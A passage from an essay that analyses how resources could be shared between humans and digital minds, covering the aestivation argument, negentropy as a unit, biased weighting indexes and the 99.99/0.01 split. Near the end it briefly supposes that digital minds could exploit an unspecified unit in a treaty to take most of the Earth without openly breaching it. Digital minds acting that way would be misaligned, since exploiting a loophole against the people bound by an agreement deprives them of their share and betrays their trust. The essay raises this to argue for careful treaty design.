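bits. Take two insulated blocks of aluminium, each a little over a kilogram, with a heat capacity of 1,000 joules per kelvin. One is at 600 K and the other at 300 K. An engine that runs on the heat flowing between them can power the erasing and put the bits' entropy into the colder block. It stops when both blocks reach 450 K. By then their entropy has risen by

1,000 × ln(450² / (600 × 300)) = 118 joules per kelvin,

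which is enough to absorb 1.2×10²⁵ bits. If the insulation lasted, the number would be the same in a trillion years.

The blocks still contain all their energy, so their owner can also benefit from waiting. Once the background has cooled, an engine running between it and the warm blocks could erase about 3.5×10⁵⁸ more bits. Each bit erased early reduces that number by exactly one. In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, a summary for general readers on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says there is no "penalty for early withdrawal".

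Bennett and colleagues also built a model in which the original argument works. Its unusual energy store can do plenty of work but can't absorb entropy, so all the entropy has to go into the background. A civilisation with only such stores should wait, but the stores in the real universe can absorb entropy. Bennett and colleagues think the original paper confused energy with free energy.

They agree that waiting pays once a civilisation has done two things. It has to control all the matter it can reach, well enough to stop free energy from going to waste, and it has to use up every difference within that matter until everything is at the same temperature. Only the difference between this matter and the background is then left to exploit. Matter with heat capacity C and temperature T_R can erase

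N = C / (k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

bits before it cools to the background temperature T. For one of the aluminium blocks at 300 K, this is 1.1×10²⁸ bits with today's background and 1.2×10⁵⁸ with the coldest one. An owner who starts today and then uses each small drop in the background's temperature gains almost nothing after the first round, because halving the size of a drop cuts the bits it provides to a quarter. Even at this stage, a civilisation could avoid waiting by sealing some of the background radiation in an insulated box and putting its entropy there, for as long as it had matter to build more boxes.

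Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarised his argument fairly, but he and his co-authors don't seem to have published a reply. He and Hanson had already discussed the problem three years before the original paper. Hanson argued on a mailing list that the limited resource is free energy, which can erase the same number of bits at a wide range of temperatures. Sandberg (2014), in *for the fermi paradox fans*, accepted that something like a store of angular momentum could take up entropy, but suspected that making such stores would take more free energy now than in the far future. Hanson (2014) answered that the maximum local entropy doesn't change as the universe expands, which makes the reason to wait less obvious. Even if Sandberg's suspicion is correct, it applies only to stores that someone has to make, and plenty already exist in nature.

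In Clearer Thinking's *Physical limits and the long-term future* (2024), Sandberg himself explained that swapping a bit for a known zero can take no energy, but that the blank memory eventually runs out. Bennett and colleagues would agree with both points. They seem to be right about the thermodynamics, since the universe is nowhere near running out of blank memory.

One objection that matters in practice came from a reader of Overcoming Bias, who argued that some heat always leaks, so erasing bits early gives up part of the reward for waiting. Bennett and colleagues accept that a civilisation loses this reward if it releases heat into the background too soon. Every data centre does that today, because its heat goes into the air and then into space.

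If Bennett and colleagues are right, negentropy is a better unit than energy for shares that people will use at different dates. A grant of 10⁴⁰ bits can erase the same number of errors in any century, while the amount of computing a billion joules can support depends on how cold the surroundings are when the energy is used. Bits can also measure human consumption, because the argument applies to anything that uses up negentropy. At 300 K, a body that gives off 120 watts of heat uses about 4×10²² bits a second, and the example digital mind, which runs on one kilowatt, uses about 3.5×10²³.

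A bit of negentropy doesn't buy a fixed amount of thought, though, because computers waste less when they run slowly. If an operation takes time t, friction costs roughly a/t and correcting the errors that occur in the meantime costs roughly bt, where a and b depend on the hardware. The cheapest operation takes

t = √(a/b)

A patient mind can therefore think more with the same bits by starting now and running slowly, but staying dormant first doesn't help.

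Later work shows that cold surroundings aren't always best, even for a computer powered by a star. In *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, Wright (2023) finds that when building material is limited, the best Dyson sphere (a collector surrounding a star) is generally very small and hot. Halving a computer's temperature doubles the bits it can erase per joule, but it then needs sixteen times the surface area to radiate the same power. When matter is scarcer than energy, it can be better to use energy less efficiently in order to save matter.

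### What waiting loses

Stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the light. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star radiates away only about 0.07 percent of its mass over its lifetime, so a civilisation that could turn any matter into energy would lose little by letting stars burn. Nobody knows how to convert matter that way on a large scale. A digital mind that depends on sunlight would lose nearly all its energy by waiting, because the Sun will leave its stable phase in about five billion years, long before the universe cools enough to double the value of a joule. Another reader of Overcoming Bias recommended a compromise: "Gather your hydrogen now. Use it later."

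The expansion of space also carries galaxies out of reach. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most galaxies in images like the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed our event horizon, so light that leaves them today will never reach us. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls everything we could still influence the *affectable universe*. It includes about 20 billion galaxies, and we lose about one part in five billion each year, or four galaxies. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, considers this rather slow and sees no need for a desperate rush.

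The loss is slow, but it is still four times faster than the gain from cooling. A civilisation could avoid much of it by claiming distant matter before going dormant. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilisation that stayed in its own supercluster would have about 1/70,000 of the mass it could have reached by travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light. If waiting multiplied computation by 10³⁰, the gain would far outweigh that loss, but without the multiplier, staying would waste nearly all the matter the civilisation could have reached.

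Long waits also make debts hard to collect. Typical clusters of galaxies will be isolated from each other in about 120 billion years, so a creditor in one could no longer collect from a debtor in another. Agreements on Earth are likely to fail much sooner. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg said that he had fitted survival curves to data on past civilisations and found that their risk of collapse stayed roughly constant as they aged. If a claim has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, it has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

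Storing energy solely to benefit from cooling makes sense if the yearly risk of losing it is below about one in 20 billion. Sandberg and colleagues think automatic guardians with many backup copies could last for an extremely long time. That may be possible, but nothing built so far comes close to this standard. An insecure agreement is also worse for savers than for people who use each installment as it arrives, because a collapse can wipe out everything a saver has stored.

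### Reserving resources that others need now

A patient party may want to control far more than it currently uses. Sandberg and colleagues expect sleeping civilisations to leave behind machines that stop newcomers from reducing the value of their territory, for example by banning self-replicating probes. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe gives a civilisation another reason to take control of as much matter as it can, even matter that is inert today.

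Whether a party that isn't using its share may keep others out should depend partly on whether the resource can be saved. Sunlight that falls on an empty field can't be saved for later. An equal share of the world's farmland is a little over half a hectare, the land that feeds an average person. If a paused mind left its share idle, it would keep that land from others and gain nothing, provided that farming wouldn't ruin the soil. A treaty could let the mind keep the land but require it to rent the land out during the pause, with the mind keeping the rent as savings.

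Uranium and other fuels are a harder case, because using them now leaves less for later. If the aestivation argument is right, a digital mind that cared only about total computation could have a very serious objection to every human meal. A person's food for one day contains about 10 megajoules. That energy could erase about 4×10²⁷ bits at room temperature today, or about 4×10⁵⁹ if saved until the universe reached its coldest background temperature.

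The objection fails for food grown with sunlight, because the energy would otherwise have escaped into space. For stored fuel, the reply from Bennett and colleagues weakens the objection without removing it. The negentropy would be no more useful later than now, but burning the fuel also releases heat, and a distant civilisation that could have kept that heat would lose a possible reward for waiting. It seems wrong to let anyone go hungry for a reward that depends on storage lasting a trillion years.

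A patient party with access to the whole Sun could be generous. Ten billion people who each used 2.3 kilowatts, today's world average, would need 3.6×10³⁰ joules over the next five billion years. The Sun gives off that much in under three hours. On Earth today, however, a reserve of fuel for sleeping minds could compete with heating and fertiliser, and people have the stronger claim to as much as they need to live. Paused minds would lose little as long as a replacement arrived eventually, so anyone who takes their fuel should also have to build the solar panels that will replace it.

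## How the choice of unit changes who gains

Interest and storage can make equal shares unequal over time, but the choice of unit can favour one side from the first day. Suppose a treaty gives every mind a yearly allowance of 1,000 units, and each resource it holds counts against the allowance according to a weight. If a hectare of farmland counts as 2,000 units, a human's half hectare uses the whole allowance and leaves nothing for heating. At 20 units per hectare, it uses only 1 percent. Each side therefore gains when the things it needs have low weights and the things it doesn't need have high ones.

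### How far the weights can move the answer

Suppose a year of human life takes amounts h₁, h₂ and so on of various resources, and a year of digital life takes d₁, d₂ and so on. With weights w, the cost of the digital year relative to the human one is

R = (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ)

Let s₁ be the fraction of the human's total cost that comes from the first resource, or w₁h₁ divided by the whole lower line, and define the other fractions in the same way. If the human needs at least a little of everything, then

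R = s₁(d₁/h₁) + … + sₙ(dₙ/hₙ)

because w₁d₁ equals w₁h₁ times d₁/h₁. The fractions add up to 1, so R is an average of the ratios for the single resources. It can't be lower than the lowest of them or higher than the highest.

The example digital mind uses 0.57 times as much energy as an average human (1.3 kilowatts against 2.3) and 0.008 times as much land (40 square metres, mostly solar panels, against half a hectare). If energy makes up 60 percent of the human's cost, R is 0.6 × 0.57 + 0.4 × 0.008, or about 0.34. Whatever weights we give these two resources, the digital mind costs at most 0.57 times as much as the human.

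A plain average of the ratios, without the fractions, can give contradictory results. Suppose a digital mind uses twice as much of one resource as a human and half as much of another. The average of 2 and ½ is 1.25, so the digital mind seems to use 25 percent more resources than the human. But the human's ratios are ½ and 2, so the human also seems to use 25 percent more than the digital mind.

The limits on R disappear once the list includes food and chips. A digital mind needs no food, so its ratio for food is zero. A human needs no chips, so the ratio for chips is infinite. Suppose the index counts only these two things. A human needs 270 kilograms of wheat a year and a digital mind needs 8,760 accelerator-hours, so

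R = 8,760 × (weight of an hour) / (270 × weight of a kilogram)

At October's market prices, an hour counts as much as 13.7 kilograms, and the digital mind costs 444 times as much as the human. If an hour counted as much as 31 grams, the two would cost the same. If it counted as much as one small grain of wheat, the human would cost 1,000 times as much as the digital mind. Every positive value of R is possible with some choice of weights.

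### The price of one human in digital minds

The figures from earlier sections give a very different exchange rate for each measure:

| Measure | One human for a year | One digital mind for a year | Digital minds that cost as much as one human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market prices | $8,000 | $24,000 | 0.33 |
| Energy | 2.3 kW | 1.3 kW | 1.8 |
| Land | 5,000 m² | 40 m² | 125 |
| Mass | 300 tonnes | 11 kg | 27,000 |
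| Compute | none | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 0 |

The $8,000 is a rounded figure for household spending per person worldwide. The 300 tonnes are the soil that grows an adult's wheat, and the 11 kilograms are the digital mind's share of a rack.

Digital minds would prefer a treaty that divided resources by mass, since the mass that supports one human would support 27,000 of them. Humans would prefer one that counted only compute, because their land, food and fuel wouldn't count against their allowance.

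Negotiators could also argue about what to count in each row. The human's cost of $8,000 would fall to $54 for someone who lived on wheat alone, and an American who spends $60,000 costs as much as two and a half digital minds. If all of the digital mind's petabyte of memory has to be fast, the figure for mass drops from 27,000 to three.

Choosing weights so that a year of human or digital life uses exactly one unit would not settle the dispute, because people could still disagree about what counts as one mind. Shiller points out that one could measure the scale of digital minds by the number of individuals, the computation they perform, their welfare or their effect on society. One model on one cluster of chips might also provide conversations for a hundred virtual friends, and it is unclear whether that would be one mind or a hundred.

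*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the AI chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once with today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion with a model that needs less compute. If each agent counted as a mind, which is a big assumption, and resources were divided per mind, the chips' owner could get at least ten times as many claims from the same chips by choosing the model that needs less compute.

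### Better chips and cheaper food

The next table shows how many digital minds use as many resources as one human after two possible changes. In the first, the same mind needs a tenth as many chips, and the price, power and weight of each chip stay the same. In the second, food, on which people now spend a quarter of their money, takes a tenth of the money, fuel, land and soil it takes now.

| Measure | Today | Chips ten times more efficient | Food ten times cheaper |
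|---|---|---|---|
| Market prices | 0.33 | 3.3 | 0.26 |
| Energy | 1.8 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Land | 125 | 1,250 | 13 |
| Mass | 27,000 | 270,000 | 2,700 |
| Compute | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The order reverses only in the market prices row, where better chips take the digital mind from three times as expensive as the human to less than a third as expensive. In the other rows, a tenfold change isn't enough to reverse the order, although it would greatly change any division based on them.

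The result also depends on how the chips improve. If they used a tenth of the electricity but were no faster, the figures for energy and land would rise tenfold. The figure for mass would stay the same, and the figure for prices would hardly change, because electricity is a small part of a chip's rent. Likewise, if food became cheaper without using less land or fuel, only the figure for prices would change.

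Real chips have already improved more than tenfold on one test. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded coding work and counts how many AI agents a system can serve at once. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* lists 2,600 agents per megawatt for NVIDIA's older H200 and 61,400 for its GB300, a 24-fold improvement. The number per chip rose 41-fold, from 1.4 to 57.5. NVIDIA's results are for the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the company advertises up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt.

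Each agent on the GB300 uses about 16 watts, slightly less than a human brain. If such an agent were a mind, one human would use as much energy as 140 of them, compared with six on the H200.

The supply of compute to be shared also grows faster when measured in agents instead of operations. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A fixed grant of operations per second to digital minds would therefore have run almost 1.8 times as many agents at the end of the year as at the start.

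Compute can become more expensive even as chips become more cost-effective. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as NVIDIA's P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but performs about 200 times as well, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. Yet SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents rose 40 percent in 2026, when demand for AI surged. A digital mind running on rented H100s would have become more expensive relative to a human, even though it needed the same resources as before.

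Whether digital minds get cheaper to run also depends on whether their abilities stay the same. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the most advanced models rises by a factor of 3 to 18. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the fall at 13-fold a year since 2023. A mind that kept its present abilities could soon be very cheap to run, while one that always upgraded to the latest abilities could cost more each year.

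### The 99.99 to 0.01 percent split

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. They argue that the split would produce about 99.99 percent as much total well-being as giving everything to super-beneficiaries. For ordinary humans, it might be over 90 percent as desirable as giving everything to humans, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

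It is an attractive compromise, but people's prospects under it depend on what the 0.01 percent is a percentage of:

| 0.01 percent of | Amount | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's output | 3.8×10²² W | 220,000 times the sunlight Earth intercepts |
| The mass of the eight planets | 2.7×10²³ kg | less than a twentieth of Earth |
| The mass of the Sun and planets | 2.0×10²⁶ kg | 33 Earths |
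| The mass of the four rocky planets | 1.2×10²¹ kg | less than Earth's oceans |
| Earth's land | 1.5 million hectares | 1.8 m² per person |

The Sun gives off 3.8×10²⁶ watts, and Earth intercepts 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ of that. So 0.01% of the Sun's output is about 220,000 times the power Earth intercepts. Split equally among eight billion people, that 0.01% would give each person nearly 5 terawatts, about a quarter of what humanity uses now.

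The eight planets together have 447 times Earth's mass, of which Jupiter accounts for 318. Humans would get 0.045 Earths, which is less than the mass of Mercury. Taken from Earth's surface downwards, that share would be a layer roughly 160 kilometres thick. This is much deeper than anyone has ever dug, but if someone removed the other 95 percent of the planet, the remaining gravity would be too weak to hold the air.

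The Sun has 333,000 times the mass of Earth, so including it raises the human share to 33 Earth masses. But nearly all of the added mass is hydrogen and helium, which can't be used as farmland.

The calculation can also start from an outcome people might want, such as keeping Earth and nothing else. That takes 0.000000045 percent of the sunlight, far less than Shulman and Bostrom offer, but 0.22 percent of the planets' mass, 22 times what they offer. Keeping Earth therefore looks like a concession five million times larger when measured in planetary mass than in sunlight.

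With today's resources, the split would kill almost everyone. Each person would have a quarter of a watt, but their food alone provides 120 watts. Humans would also get about 1,500 of the 15 million H100-equivalents that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January, though losing the rest of the compute would be much easier to survive than losing the energy. The split would therefore have to wait until the total was large enough. This isn't an objection to Shulman and Bostrom's proposal, because they have a far richer future in mind.

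Defining the split in money wouldn't be safe either. If the world economy grew 10,000-fold, 0.01 percent of its income would match everything people earn today. But growing wheat for eight billion people takes about 4 percent of Earth's land. Even if all land cost the same and humans spent their entire 0.01 percent on rent, they could afford that land only if land rents were at most 0.25 percent of the world's spending.

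The figure of 99.99 percent also assumes that total well-being is proportional to the resource being divided. Letting humans keep Earth would reduce digital minds' potential well-being by less than a billionth if they run out of energy long before matter, but could reduce it by 0.22 percent if they run out of matter first. Setting a separate percentage for each resource would therefore suit both sides better than giving humans 0.01 percent of everything. Humans could keep all of Earth's land and give up most of their 0.01 percent of sunlight, which they would struggle to use.

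It is less certain that humans would find the split 90 percent as good as owning everything. Suppose the benefit is zero at 120 watts per person and rises by the same amount with each doubling of energy. Going from 120 watts per person to the Sun's whole output takes about 48 doublings. Keeping only 0.01 percent of that output gives up 13 of them, leaving 73 percent of the benefit. People would lose much less if their benefits level off faster, which seems likely for anyone who already has terawatts.

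Shulman and Bostrom think such an arrangement would be harder to keep stable than to describe, since digital minds would eventually outnumber and outpace humans. It would be less stable still if the treaty didn't specify the unit. If it promised humans 0.01 percent of "resources", digital minds could later choose planetary mass as the unit and take most of the Earth without openly breaking the treaty.

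### Agreeing on weights before anyone knows who gains

A defender of weighted units could reply that bias does no harm if the parties agree on the weights before anyone knows which side will gain. If two people cut a cake unevenly and then draw lots for the pieces, neither can complain that the cutting was rigged. Similarly, behind Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, people choose principles of justice without knowing what position they will have in society.

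This is a good reply when the parties really don't know who would gain, which is partly true for energy. Under Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for matching a brain, a digital mind could need from 13 watts to 130 kilowatts, including overheads. One human would use as much energy as 180 digital minds at the low end, or 1/57 of one at the high end. Prices are similarly uncertain. Humans and developers negotiating today over how much weight to give a kilowatt couldn't be sure whom a high weight would hurt.

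The parties would be much less uncertain about land and mass, since humans need more of both across Carlsmith's whole range, and everyone already knows that humans eat and digital minds don't. For these resources, the parties would have to *imagine* not knowing whether they were human, and people who will live with the result may not be very good at that.

The parties would also need to agree on how likely they were to turn out to be digital. Shiller's projections for the coming decades run from millions of digital minds to tens of billions. If one million digital minds lived alongside eight billion humans, a random mind would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being digital. With 80 billion digital minds, the chance would be 10 in 11, and someone who looked only at average prospects would choose weights that suited digital minds. But these odds would themselves depend on the weights the parties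 chose, because a low weight on chips and energy lets a given allowance support more digital minds.

Even if people agreed on the odds, they would still need a way to compare one mind's gains with another's losses. Shulman and Bostrom cite a 1953 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that, under certain assumptions, the best policy maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility, but does not determine the weights.

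Uncertainty also doesn't make every gamble acceptable. Suppose a coin toss decided whether humans or digital minds got all the farmland for ten years. The toss would treat both sides equally, but humans would starve if they lost, while digital minds could pause or get their power from deserts. People who might turn out to be human would have a strong reason to guarantee food before agreeing on any weights. Those who might turn out to be digital would probably want a guarantee that their saved state would be kept and eventually run again.

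The weights would then need a rule for revision, because better chips would make them increasingly favor one side, and by then everyone would know which side. The parties could agree on a formula in advance, but they would have to decide how to measure efficiency, as they would for a capability-indexed share.

Finally, someone would have to represent minds that don't exist yet. Developers would know these minds best, but they might profit from weights that let them run more copies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to uphold an arrangement that protects humans. They also ask whether it is wrong to engineer a mind's preferences to secure its consent. Such consent would be poor evidence that the weights were fair, because a developer could build a mind that was equally happy with any other weights.
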